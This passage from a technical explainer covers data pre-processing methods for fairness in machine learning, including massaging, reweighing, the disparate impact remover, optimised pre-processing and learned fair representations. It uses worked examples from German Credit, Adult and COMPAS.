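For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data until each cell has the right size. Uniform sampling picks records at random within a cell, and preferential sampling duplicates or deletes those nearest the decision boundary. On German Credit, preferential sampling would delete 16 women with bad credit and 16 men with good credit, and duplicate 16 women with good credit and 16 men with bad credit. The remaining labels would all be true, but 32 borrowers would be missing from the data. *FairWASP* (2023) describes an algorithm that chooses which records to delete or duplicate. The algorithm minimises the Wasserstein distance between the original and new distributions,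 roughly the total movement needed to turn one into the other, while keeping the groups' base rates close to equal.

### What the weights do to predictions

True labels do not guarantee harmless predictions. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain the effect for a logistic regression that includes group membership. With enough data and a correctly specified model, reweighing shifts the log-odds of every prediction in group s by

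logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | S = s)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). On German Credit, this would multiply every woman's odds of good credit by 1.27 and every man's by 0.89. A woman with a predicted chance of 0.45 would move to 0.51, and a man with 0.52 would move to 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5, both decisions change. Reweighing therefore ends up changing outcomes for borderline cases, much as massaging does, but in the model's predictions instead of the training records.

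The smaller group gets the larger shift, because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate. Ionescu and colleagues measured the consequences in 3,000 rounds of simulation with accurate labels. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had a medical condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighing reduced the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions (predictions that a person has the condition) from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so an aggregate test would not have revealed the harm.

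The weights only halved the gap, even though the weighted training data had no gap. In the simulation, the groups differed by 0.7 in log-odds among people with the same other features, but their overall rates differed by only about 0.34. The weights remove only the difference in overall rates, which may explain why a gap remained.

Reweighing worked much better when the minority had the lower base rate. The minority's share of missed cases fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0. Women in German Credit are also a minority with a lower base rate. The general pattern held for six types of model, but reweighing can also create a gap between groups. A decision tree missed almost equal shares of both groups' cases before reweighing, but the shares differed by 4.3 points afterwards.

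Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the labels. If a clinic has failed to record many of a group's cases, raising that group's predictions may correct an error. Either way, a team that uses reweighing should compare each group's error rates before and after, because parity scores and overall accuracy won't show which group's predictions got worse.

### The original experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested massaging, reweighing and the two sampling schemes on Adult, a Dutch census and a dataset on crime in US communities. They changed only the training data and measured accuracy on the original labels. For a decision tree on Adult, deleting the sex column did not reduce the gap in predictions, which went from 16.5 to 16.7 percentage points. Preferential sampling reduced it to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. With a nearest-neighbour model, preferential sampling reduced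 the gap from 17.9 points to 0.1.

Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity, while reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse. This is some evidence that it is better to change selected records than to spread the changes over a whole cell. In models that react strongly to individual records, such as decision trees, the changes improved parity more but also reduced accuracy more. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they have the same weakness as all tests on labels that may be biased.

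Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable if the labels come from a biased process, but they saw no neutral way to decide which labels were wrong. They call massaging "rather intrusive" and present reweighing as the way to avoid changing labels. They also note that removing the whole gap is often too strict, since a legitimate factor may explain part of it. For example, a car insurer may charge men more if more of them have had accidents, as long as it bases the price on the accidents.

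### Local massaging and explainable differences

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) addressed this last problem in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. Their main example is an imaginary university where 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to study medicine or computer science. Medicine is harder to get into and more popular with women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: accepted / applied | 120 / 800 (15%) | 50 / 200 (25%) |
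| Computer science: accepted / applied | 70 / 200 (35%) | 360 / 800 (45%) |
| All | 190 / 1,000 (19%) | 410 / 1,000 (41%) |

To find how much of the 22-point gap the choice of programme explains, they first estimate the rate at which each programme e would have accepted everyone without bias. They use the average of the two groups' rates:

P*(e) = [P(Y = 1 | e, S = a) + P(Y = 1 | e, S = d)] / 2

Explained gap = Σₑ [P(e | S = a) − P(e | S = d)] × P*(e)

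This gives acceptance rates of 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would have accepted 24% of women and 36% of men, so applicants' choice of programme explains 12 points of the gap and the remaining 10 are unexplained.

Local massaging removes only the unexplained part. It splits the data by programme, trains a ranker within each programme, and changes borderline labels until women and men there both have the rate P*(e). In the example, it promotes 40 women in medicine and 10 in computer science, and demotes 10 men in medicine and 40 in computer science, for a total of 100 changes. Ordinary massaging would change 220 labels, in 110 pairs, to bring both groups to 30%.

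The extra 120 changes are an overcorrection, which is easiest to see in another of their examples, where medicine accepts 20% of both sexes and computer science accepts 40% of both. Women's overall rate is still 24% and men's 36%. Ordinary massaging would promote 60 women and demote 60 men, although neither programme treated the sexes differently, while local massaging would change no labels. Real admissions data can look like this. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of men and 35% of women to graduate study, yet a comparison within departments found a small bias in favour of women.

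Pooling all applicants to a programme would be simpler than averaging the two rates, but in the first example it would give medicine a rate of 17%, because most of its applicants are women, and bias has already lowered their rate. Everyone who applied to medicine would then inherit part of the bias against women. Averaging avoids this if assessors gave men a bonus and women an equal penalty, so that about the same fraction of each group ended up on the wrong side of the threshold. If the university had judged men correctly and only marked women down, the men's rates would be the right target.

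On the Adult dataset, Žliobaitė and colleagues treated each feature in turn as the legitimate explanation. Ordinary massaging often reversed the unexplained gap, most clearly when marital status was the explanation. Local massaging brought the gap close to zero in nearly every case, but worked less well on the Dutch census. Accuracy on the original labels fell by at most 5%.

The most difficult decision is which factors count as legitimate, and the paper leaves it to the law and to experts in the field. The relationship column in Adult would explain much of the income gap, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it mostly restates a person's sex. Weekly working hours, which average 36.4 for women and 42.4 for men, are more defensible. Even then, the method assumes that the explanatory factor is itself free of discrimination. If the university had discouraged women from applying for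 computer science, local massaging would treat the resulting gap as explained and preserve it.

### A recent way to choose the labels

Massaging relies on one ranker to choose which labels to change. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) instead scores each record by how far its label disagrees with those of its ten nearest neighbours (weight 0.6), how uncertain a classifier is about the record (0.2), and how much changing the label would help parity (0.2). It then changes the labels of the highest-scoring records.

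Sulaiman and Roy decide how many labels to change using a rule from an earlier method, Fair-OBNC, which is available as LabelFlipping in the Aequitas toolkit. The rule lets each group's base rate differ from the overall rate by a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, it gives the same numbers as massaging on German Credit, 16 women and 16 men. With the 5% that Sulaiman and Roy used, each group's rate has to lie between 0.665 and 0.735. Men are already within this range, and promoting six women is enough to bring women into it. The disparate impact ratio would rise from 0.897 to 0.923. A small tolerance can therefore avoid most of the label changes, but it leaves most of the gap.

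They tested the method on a million bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They shuffled the age column to remove any real link between age and fraud, then added errors to the labels of applicants aged 50 and over. With 5% of those labels wrong, a model trained on the corrected data reached an AUC of 0.874 on clean test data, compared with 0.813 for Fair-OBNC. With 20% wrong, the figures were 0.799 and 0.752.

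The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the Fair-OBNC figures are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings. The added errors were also random within the older group, so a label that disagreed with its neighbours was quite likely to be wrong. Real bias can be more systematic. If a bank has misjudged most women with a certain work history, their nearest neighbours will often be other women with the same wrong label, so comparing neighbours will not reveal the error.

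## Editing features and labels under a limit on distortion

Massaging and reweighing leave the features unchanged, so a model can still use savings, schooling or job history to tell the groups apart. Other methods edit the features, and some edit the labels too. An unrestricted edit could turn any record into any other, so each method needs a rule that keeps the changes small.

### The disparate impact remover

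Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, introduced a procedure that gives a feature the same distribution in every group and leaves the labels unchanged. For one numerical feature, it works as follows.

1. Rank each person's value within their own group.
2. At each rank, take the median of the groups' values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Move everyone at that rank to the median.

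A repair level λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves:

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × median at the same rank

Suppose five women and five men have the following savings, in thousands.

| Rank in group | Woman | Man | Both, λ = 1 | Woman, λ = 0.5 | Man, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
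| 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 | 17.5 |

Full repair removes the gap of 6 between the average woman and the average man, and half repair reduces it to 3. The order within each group stays the same, so the woman with the most savings still ranks first among women.

Repair can change how people from different groups rank against each other. At full repair, a woman with savings of 8 moves to 12 and a man with the same savings moves to 6. She also overtakes the man who had 12, because he moves to 9. This makes sense if the feature is a test that understates women's ability, since a woman's rank among women may be a better guide to her ability than her score. But savings are an actual amount of money, and full repair makes the figure false for all ten people in the table.

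Feldman and colleagues proved that using the median minimises the total Wasserstein distance between the groups' original distributions and the new one. With two groups, however, any common value between the woman's and the man's gives the same total, and the midpoint differs only in splitting the change evenly.

The purpose of the repair is to stop anyone from guessing a person's group from the features. Feldman and colleagues connect this to the four-fifths threshold. Suppose a decision rule selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and has a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 or less. It then selects at least 1.25β of the other group. Someone who guesses that all selected people belong to the better-off group, and all rejected people to the disadvantaged one, has an average error over the two groups of at most

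(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

If β is 0.4, the required error is 0.45. So if nobody can guess the group with an average error of 0.45 or less, no rule that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group can fall to the threshold. This is the ratio version of McNamara and colleagues' bound on the gap, and it becomes useless when β is close to zero because the required error is then almost 0.5.

### What the remover breaks

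The proof that full repair hides a person's group covers only a single feature, but the procedure repairs each column separately. Suppose women with high savings tend to have long employment, while men with high savings tend to have short employment. After repair, each column has the same distribution for both groups, but people keep their ranks within their own group. High savings combined with long employment therefore still suggest that the person is a woman.

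Repairing each feature separately can also produce implausible records. For example, suppose a 20-year-old woman has worked for four years, which is long for the women in the data. If the man with the same age rank among men is 22, and the man with the same employment rank has worked for 14 years, moving each of her values halfway to the corresponding man's gives a 21-year-old with nine years of work.

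An edited value can be plausible and still lose its meaning. If a woman has 12 years of schooling, which may mean she finished secondary school, and the man at the same rank has 16, both records show 14 after editing. That corresponds to neither person's qualifications, and a lender could no longer use the column to check who has a degree. Ties are also common in years of schooling, so a method based on ranks needs a rule for handling hundreds of people with exactly 12 years.

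Feldman and colleagues offer a second form of partial repair that uses only values already in the data. This avoids inventing values such as 13.5 years of schooling, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Neither form handles categories without a natural order, such as occupation. Feldman and colleagues dropped those columns in their experiments, and a team that keeps them leaves a way to guess a person's group.

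The loss of useful information varied greatly between datasets. With sex as the sensitive attribute on Adult, full repair lowered a model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two labels, from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with people split at age 25, balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Partial repair can avoid such a loss, but some partially repaired datasets produced ratios above 1, meaning the model favoured the previously disadvantaged group.

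### Optimised pre-processing

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, directly limit how much one person's record may change, which the remover does not. Their method edits features and labels together, using a randomised mapping. For each combination of group s, features x and label y, the mapping gives the probability of each possible new combination of features and label. The group stays the same.

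Let X̂ and Ŷ be the new features and label. The method chooses the probabilities that

minimise Δ(P(X̂, Ŷ), P(X, Y))

subject to two constraints:

|P(Ŷ = y | S = s) / P(Ŷ = y | S = t) − 1| ≤ ε, for each label y and each pair of groups s and t

E[δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | S = s, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c, for each kind of record

The objective, Δ, measures how far the new dataset's overall distribution is from the original's. Keeping Δ small is meant to preserve utility, so that a model trained on the new data resembles one trained on the old.

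The first constraint limits discrimination in both labels, which makes it stricter than the usual disparate impact ratio. In German Credit, men's rate of good credit is 12% higher than women's, but women's rate of bad credit is 27% higher than men's. With the limit ε set at 0.2, the gap in good credit would be allowed but the gap in bad credit would not. Calmon and colleagues warn that the constraint may be needlessly strict when a label is rare. An alternative version compares each group's rate with a target rate instead of with other groups' rates.

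The second constraint limits distortion. The analyst defines a function δ that assigns a penalty to every possible edit, and the average penalty for each kind of record must stay within its limit, c. This prevents the method from making large changes to the records of a rare kind of person, which an average over the whole dataset could obscure.

Without the limit on distortion, the method could replace every record's features and label with those of a person drawn at random from the whole dataset. The overall distribution would stay the same and every group would have the same base rate, so the method would fully meet both its objective and the discrimination constraint. But no record would describe the person it belonged to, and a team that checks only aggregate statistics could miss this complete loss of fidelity.

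For suitable choices of Δ, the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution instead of stopping at a local optimum.

### Writing a distortion table

For COMPAS, Calmon and colleagues used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), three bands for prior offences (0, 1 to 3, more than 3) and two charge levels. The table gives the penalty they set for each edit and the highest probability that edit could have under a distortion limit of 0.5 if it were the only edit. They square the penalties for features before adding them.

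| Edit | Penalty | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Age moves to the next band | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prior offences move to the next band | 1 | 0.5 |
| Charge changes between felony and misdemeanour | 2 (squared: 4) | 0.125 |
| Label changes from reoffended to did not reoffend | 2 | 0.25 |
| Age or prior offences move by two bands | 10,000 | almost 0 |
| Label changes from did not reoffend to reoffended | 10,000 | almost 0 |

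Changes to a record's features and label count toward the same distortion limit. If a record has a 0.3 probability of moving to the next age band, 0.2 of the limit is left, enough for a 0.1 probability of changing its label from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend".

An analyst forbids an edit by giving it a huge penalty. The penalty can depend on the whole record, so in loan data the analyst could forbid any result in which a person has worked for more years than their age allows. The remover can't enforce such a rule because it treats each column separately.

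For Adult, the researchers limited probabilities instead. They capped the probability of changing someone's age by a decade at 0.05 and forbade larger changes in age. They also forbade reducing someone's schooling or increasing it by more than a year. They capped the probability of lowering someone's income label, with age unchanged, at 0.1.

Raising an income label while leaving age and schooling unchanged carried no penalty. The rules therefore protected people from unfavourable edits but did not limit how many low-income people could receive a false high-income label. Only the objective discouraged these false labels. A team that cares about fidelity should also penalise favourable edits.

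### Whose records changed

An earlier version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), reports how the edits changed the recorded reoffending rates in about 5,000 COMPAS records, with ε at 0.1 and a budget of 0.5.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| White women | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Black men | 0.593 | 0.404 |
| White men | 0.430 | 0.404 |

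Nearly a third of the Black men recorded as reoffending received the favourable label, compared with about 6% of the White men and, on balance, none of the women. White women had the lowest rate, 0.367, which effectively set the target for everyone else at 0.404, 10% higher and the most that ε allows. Since labels could change in only one direction, the overall share of favourable labels rose. The calculation does not test whether the men whose labels changed were wrongly recorded as reoffending.

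The reported results do not fit the printed penalties. With a penalty of 2 and a budget of 0.5, at most a quarter of the reoffending labels could change, which would leave Black men's rate at 0.445 or higher. The results fit a penalty of about 1. This mismatch is a reason to check a published distortion function against the edits it produces when reusing it.

The method also changed features. For young Black men who had reoffended, the most common edit after the label change was a move from the under-25 band to the 25-to-45 band. The reoffending rate rose among White men aged 25 to 45 with one to three prior offences. The rules practically forbade changing anyone's label to reoffended, so the rate probably rose because the method moved records of reoffenders into this category from others. The transformed data is therefore a poor source for studying how age relates to reoffending.

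On the Adult dataset, Calmon and colleagues required each combination of sex and race to have a high-income rate within 15% of the overall rate. Rates rose most for educated older women and for younger women with only eight years of schooling. Men's rates fell by much less, and minorities' rates rose slightly.

After these edits, the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new distributions was only 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 2, even though the share of women in Adult with a high income had to rise from about 11% to about 20%. The share for everyone was 24%. The distance stayed small because the objective does not account for group membership, so a high-income label given to a woman can offset one taken from a man of similar age and schooling. Fidelity checks should therefore compare distributions within each group as well as overall.

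Models trained on the transformed data came close to the chosen limits on discrimination but lost some accuracy. On COMPAS, they lost more accuracy than models trained on learned fair representations. Calmon and colleagues attribute this partly to the distortion limits.

### Limits of the method

The method needs a small number of discrete categories. The COMPAS features allow 18 combinations, or 144 kinds of record once the two labels and four groups are included, with an average of about 35 records per kind. Adding five more features with five values each would create 450,000 kinds, far more than the number of records. The guarantees on discrimination and utility hold only approximately on new data, and the possible error grows with the number of kinds.

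Coarse categories also hide distortion. Changing a record from three prior offences to four adds as much measured distortion as changing it from one to thirty, because both changes move the record up one band and the method does not distinguish between numbers within a band.

Another weakness is that someone has to write the distortion function by hand. Calmon and colleagues describe their values as reasonable judgements made for demonstration, and say practitioners should adjust them. Too strict a function can make the problem impossible to solve. On COMPAS, with a distortion limit of 0.25, they found no solution once ε fell to about 0.2. Practitioners then have to choose explicitly whether to accept more distortion or more discrimination.

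The method must also transform new applicants' records. Because their labels are unknown, it averages over the possible labels, and it requires each applicant's group membership. If the law or the lender's policy prevents the trained model from using group membership, the discrimination guarantee no longer holds in general.

*Repairing without Retraining* (2019), which also uses a randomised mapping, points out that the randomness could let a loan applicant get a different result by applying several times. A lender could store the first draw and reuse it, but two applicants with identical records could still receive different decisions.

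### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The remover applies it to one column at a time. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that del Barrio and colleagues (2019) repair data using Wasserstein barycentres. A barycentre is the distribution with the lowest average transport cost from the groups' distributions.

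A method that moves whole records can account for relations between features. If full repair gives the groups the same joint distribution, no one can infer a person's group from any combination of the repaired features. This fixes the problem with savings and employment described above. However, the analyst still has to decide how a year of schooling compares with a thousand in savings, and that choice serves much the same purpose as a distortion table. Minimising the average distortion also doesn't limit the distortion for any one person, so a few unusual records may change a lot.

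FairWASP also minimises the Wasserstein distance from the original data, but it gives records whole-number weights instead of editing them. It guarantees that each label's rate in every group is within a factor of 1 + ε of that label's overall rate. On German Credit, an ε of 0.05 would require between 68.5% and 71.4% of each group to have good credit.

Whole-number problems are often slow to solve, but Vidal and Ferry report that an optimal solution to this one also solves the easier version that allows fractional weights. They also describe a follow-up method that replaces the dataset with a smaller, weighted set of synthetic records. This method minimises the same kind of distance under parity constraints, but the records no longer correspond to real people.

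### Steering to the nearest fair distribution

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) look for a smaller change than making the groups' distributions identical. They call a distribution ideal if the best possible classifier on it is exactly fair, however the user weights different errors. They then look for the ideal distribution closest to the original data, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

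For one normally distributed feature, two labels and two groups, a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if three quantities match across the groups:

- the distance between the average values for the two labels, divided by the standard deviation for the favourable label
- the ratio of the standard deviations for the two labels
- the ratio of favourable to unfavourable labels

Reweighing already achieves the last of these. The same conditions also guarantee equal acceptance rates and equalised odds.

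Suppose half of each group repays, and a credit score has a standard deviation of 10 among both repayers and defaulters. In group A, repayers average 70 and defaulters 50. In group B, the averages are 60 and 50. The best rule accepts about 84% of repayers in group A but only 69% in group B, because the score separates group B's borrowers less well. If only group B's averages may change, the nearest ideal distribution has repayers averaging 65 and defaulters 45. The best rule then accepts about 84% of repayers in both groups.

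The edit in this example also reduces data fidelity, because the score predicts repayment equally well in both groups in the steered data, while the real score is still less informative for group B. The edit also depends on whether a person repaid, which a lender does not know about a new applicant. The fairness guarantee applies to the best classifier on the steered distribution and may not hold for decisions on unsteered records.

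Finding the nearest ideal distribution is intractable in general. Sharma and colleagues give efficient algorithms for some families of distributions, such as the normal and log-normal, so the guarantee depends on the data fitting one of these families. They also steered the internal representations of a language model that predicted occupations from short biographies, and reported less bias without a significant loss of accuracy.

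### Labelling synthetic records

Synthetic records have no true labels to overwrite, so the question is which labels to give them in the first place. Burgard, Pamplona and Pinheiro (2026) developed a method that starts with a model's estimate of how likely each label is for each record. Pinheiro and Blau (2026), in *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil*, describe the calculation. It minimises

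−(average estimated probability of the assigned labels) + (B/2) × (total deviation from the target counts)

Every record receives exactly one label, and B sets the penalty for missing the targets. An analyst can make the labels fair by setting separate targets for each group so that the groups' base rates match.

For instance, four synthetic women have estimated probabilities of good credit of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and four synthetic men have 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55. Giving everyone their most likely label would produce two good labels for women and four for men. With a target of three good labels in each group, the method labels the woman at 0.4 good and the man at 0.55 bad. With only two possible labels, the method gives the good ones to the people with the highest probabilities in each group, much as massaging does with its ranker.

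Burgard and colleagues proved that the easier version of the problem, which allows fractional assignments, always has an optimal solution with whole labels. Pinheiro and Blau added that the method meets the targets exactly if every estimated probability is above zero, the targets add up to the number of records n, and B is greater than 1/n.

Pinheiro and Blau used the method on health data, without fairness targets. In tests on survey respondents, its accuracy for heart disease was 89.6%, compared with 79.4% for choosing the most likely label from the same probabilities. But they took the target counts from the true labels of the test records. A parity target deliberately departs from the recorded rates, so it may not bring the same improvement.

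Individual labels can also be unrealistic even when the counts are exact. If the estimates are right, one in five people with a 0.8 probability of good credit will have bad credit, yet the method may label everyone in that group as having good credit. The synthetic data would then make credit look more predictable from the features than it is.

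## Learned fair representations: mapping people to prototypes

Optimised pre-processing needs a hand-written table of penalties. Learned fair representations, which describe people by their closeness to a handful of prototypes, need no such table because the method learns from the data which details of each person to keep.

Zemel and colleagues developed their 2013 method from a 2011 framework by Cynthia Dwork and others, which also mapped people to an intermediate description. The earlier framework needed a measure of how similar any two people are to be supplied in advance, and its creators acknowledged that this was the hardest part. It also had no way to map people outside the original dataset. The 2013 method learns a restricted form of the similarity measure and can transform new records.

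### Prototypes and assignments

A prototype is an artificial record with a value for every feature. The analyst chooses the number of prototypes, K, and the training procedure decides where to put them. Each person then receives K assignment probabilities, which add up to 1 and are larger for nearer prototypes:

dist(xₙ, vₖ) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xₙᵢ − vₖᵢ)²

Mₙₖ = exp(−dist(xₙ, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−dist(xₙ, vⱼ))

Here xₙᵢ is person n's value for feature i, vₖᵢ is prototype k's value, and αᵢ is a learned weight that sets how much the feature counts. The second formula is a softmax, a standard way to turn a list of numbers into probabilities.

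The assignments produce a reconstruction of the person's features, x̂ₙ, and a predicted score, ŷₙ:

x̂ₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ vₖ

ŷₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ wₖ

Each prototype has a learned score wₖ between 0 and 1, which works like its probability of the favourable label. A person's predicted score is the average of the prototype scores, weighted by the person's assignments.

Suppose savings, in thousands, are the only feature and have a weight of 0.014. A borrower has savings of 4, and there are two prototypes.

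| | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 2 | 12 |
| Distance from the borrower | 0.014 × 2² = 0.056 | 0.014 × 8² = 0.896 |
| exp(−distance) | 0.946 | 0.408 |
| Assignment | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Prototype score | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The predicted score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. The reconstructed savings are 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5, compared with the true figure of 4.

Because both results are weighted averages, they can't fall outside the range of the prototypes' values. In this example, every predicted score lies between 0.2 and 0.9, and a borrower with savings of 40 is represented as having 12. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, describe the representations as "essentially categorical". They argue that the approach would be extremely difficult to use for images because it would have to build each one from a mixture of templates.

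A data producer could release the assignments, the reconstructed features or the predicted scores. Zemel and colleagues intended vendors to work from the assignments, but some toolkits turn the predicted scores into new labels.

### The objective

Training adjusts the prototypes, their scores and the feature weights together to minimise

L = Az Lz + Ax Lx + Ay Ly

The analyst chooses Az, Ax and Ay, which set the relative importance of parity, reconstruction and prediction.

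The parity term, Lz, compares the groups' average assignments. If M̄ₖ(d) is the disadvantaged group's average assignment to prototype k, and M̄ₖ(a) is the other group's, then

Lz = Σₖ |M̄ₖ(d) − M̄ₖ(a)|

This is 0 when the groups have the same average assignment to every prototype, and it is at most 2. It is meant to remove information about group membership.

The reconstruction term, Lx, measures how much of the original record is lost:

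Lx = Σₙ Σᵢ (xₙᵢ − x̂ₙᵢ)²

The borrower above adds (4 − 5)² = 1 to this sum. The term is meant to preserve details that the current prediction task may not need, so the representation can be useful for other tasks.

The prediction term, Ly, is the log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities:

Ly = Σₙ [−yₙ log ŷₙ − (1 − yₙ) log(1 − ŷₙ)]

With a score of 0.41, the borrower adds 0.89 if the recorded label is good and 0.53 if it is bad.

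The three goals conflict. Putting every prototype in the same place would reduce Lz to 0, but then all the reconstructed records would be identical. Data on a person's savings might help with both reconstruction and prediction but also reveal the person's sex.

Dataset size also affects the balance. As printed, Lx and Ly are sums over all records, while Lz compares averages. Duplicating every record would therefore double Lx and Ly but leave Lz unchanged, halving the relative importance of parity. Anyone reusing published values of Az, Ax and Ay should check whether the code sums or averages Lx and Ly.

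Calmon and colleagues criticise the objective for being indirect. It equalises the groups' assignments to prototypes rather than their outcomes, and it measures usefulness with one particular classifier. Its distortion measure, Lx, also covers only features, so only Ly limits how far people's predicted scores may be from their recorded labels, and it limits this only on average over the dataset.

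Zemel and colleagues minimised the objective with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. The objective can have many local optima, unlike the convex problem in optimised pre-processing, so the result may depend on where the search starts. Edwards and Storkey found that the method was sensitive to its settings and starting values and "could often stick during training", though they obtained good results after enough attempts. A team should train the model several times and compare the results before using any of them.

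### Equal average scores do not mean equal labels

Zemel and colleagues proved that if the groups have equal average assignments, they also have equal average predicted scores. The average score in group s, which has n_s members, is

(1/n_s) Σₙ Σₖ Mₙₖ wₖ = Σₖ wₖ M̄ₖ(s)

where the sum over n covers the members of the group. The gap between the groups is therefore

Σₖ wₖ [M̄ₖ(d) − M̄ₖ(a)]

If the average assignments are equal, every bracket is 0, so the gap is 0. The proof works for any prototype scores, so it holds even if a vendor ignores the original w and learns new scores for a different task.

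A similar argument covers small differences. Each person's assignments add up to 1, so the brackets add up to 0. The positive brackets therefore total Lz/2 and the negative ones −Lz/2, so the gap in average scores is at most Lz/2 times the difference between the highest and lowest prototype scores. If the lowest score is 0.2, the highest is 0.9 and Lz is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.007.

The guarantee applies to average scores, not to yes-or-no labels. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which one group's assignments are all 0 or 1 and the other's are in between. The table applies this case to the two prototypes above, with a cut-off of 0.5 for good credit.

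| | Assignment to prototype 2 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the women | 0 | 0.20 | Bad |
| The other half | 1 | 0.90 | Good |
| All of the men | 0.5 | 0.55 | Good |

Women and men both have an average assignment of 0.5 and an average score of 0.55, so Lz is 0. But all of the men and only half of the women receive the good label, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 reverses the advantage, because half of the women and none of the men then receive the good label.

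Anyone who sees these assignments can also tell who is a man. Zemel and colleagues argued that a small Lz means the representation holds almost no information about group membership. This is true if the producer replaces each person with a single prototype, drawn at random according to the assignment probabilities. In the example, women and men would both have a 50% chance of drawing prototype 2. But it isn't true if the producer releases the probabilities, because a model can then use each person's full set of probabilities, not just the group averages. Drawing a prototype at random would avoid this problem, but it would discard more information and could give identical applicants different results.

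### Feature weights that differ by group

In the full version of the method, each group has its own set of feature weights, so a person's record can't be transformed without information about their group. Zemel and colleagues wanted to allow for different qualities predicting success in different groups. For example, high grades in economics might be a good predictor of success at university in one community, while sporting achievement might be a better one in another. Separate weights allow grades to count more in the first community and sport to count more in the second.

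On the Adult dataset, the feature whose weight differed most between women and men was never having married, which had a higher weight for women. Zemel and colleagues took this as evidence that the method adapts its measure of similarity to each group.

Separate weights can also give people different scores when they differ only in group membership. Suppose the weight of 0.014 in the savings example applies to men, and the weight for women is 0.04. A woman with savings of 4 would then have assignments of about 0.92 and 0.08 and a score of 0.26, compared with 0.41 for a man with the same savings. The method encourages similar treatment of similar people within a group, but its objective doesn't require this across groups. A lender barred from using sex in its decisions would also have trouble justifying a transformation that uses it.

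### The 2013 experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets.

| | Records | Prediction | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital in a given year | Age over 65 |

The Health data came from the Heritage Health Prize, a competition to predict hospital stays, and had 1,157 features per patient.

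"Learning Fair Representations" compares its method with four variants of Kamiran and Calders's massaging, all using naive Bayes models. It also compares the method with ordinary logistic regression and a regularised version that penalises dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute.

"Learning Fair Representations" fixed Ax at 0.01 for its own method and tried five values of Ay (0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10) and six of Az (the same five and 0). It therefore tried 30 combinations for its own method, but only five penalty strengths for the regularised regression and four variants of massaging. This gave its own method more chances of a good setting.

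The researchers chose the settings on separate validation data, using two rules. One picked the model with the least discrimination, defined as the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions. The other picked the model with the highest accuracy minus discrimination. On test data, learned fair representations reached very low discrimination while keeping fairly high accuracy, on all three datasets and under both rules. They also had the highest consistency on every dataset. Massaging did well on Adult but much worse on Health. The regularised regression was more reliable than massaging but didn't match learned fair representations overall.

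The 2013 paper shows these results only as bar charts. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (Raff and Sylvester, 2018) lists them as numbers. These are probably for the models with the least discrimination, since the 2013 paper compares consistency only for those. The last two rows of the table are benchmarks calculated from base rates of 0.70, 0.239 and 0.15.

| | German Credit | Adult | Health |
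|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.591 | 0.702 | 0.737 |
| Discrimination | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Consistency | 0.941 | 0.811 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy if everyone's score equals the base rate | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.745 |
| Accuracy if everyone gets the commoner label | 0.700 | 0.761 | 0.850 |

On Health, the model appears to have given every patient practically the same score, since identical predictions would produce a discrimination of 0 and a consistency of 1. Identical yes-or-no labels would have given an accuracy of about 0.85 or 0.15. The actual accuracy of 0.737 fits a score of about 0.16 for everyone, which is close to the share of patients who went to hospital.

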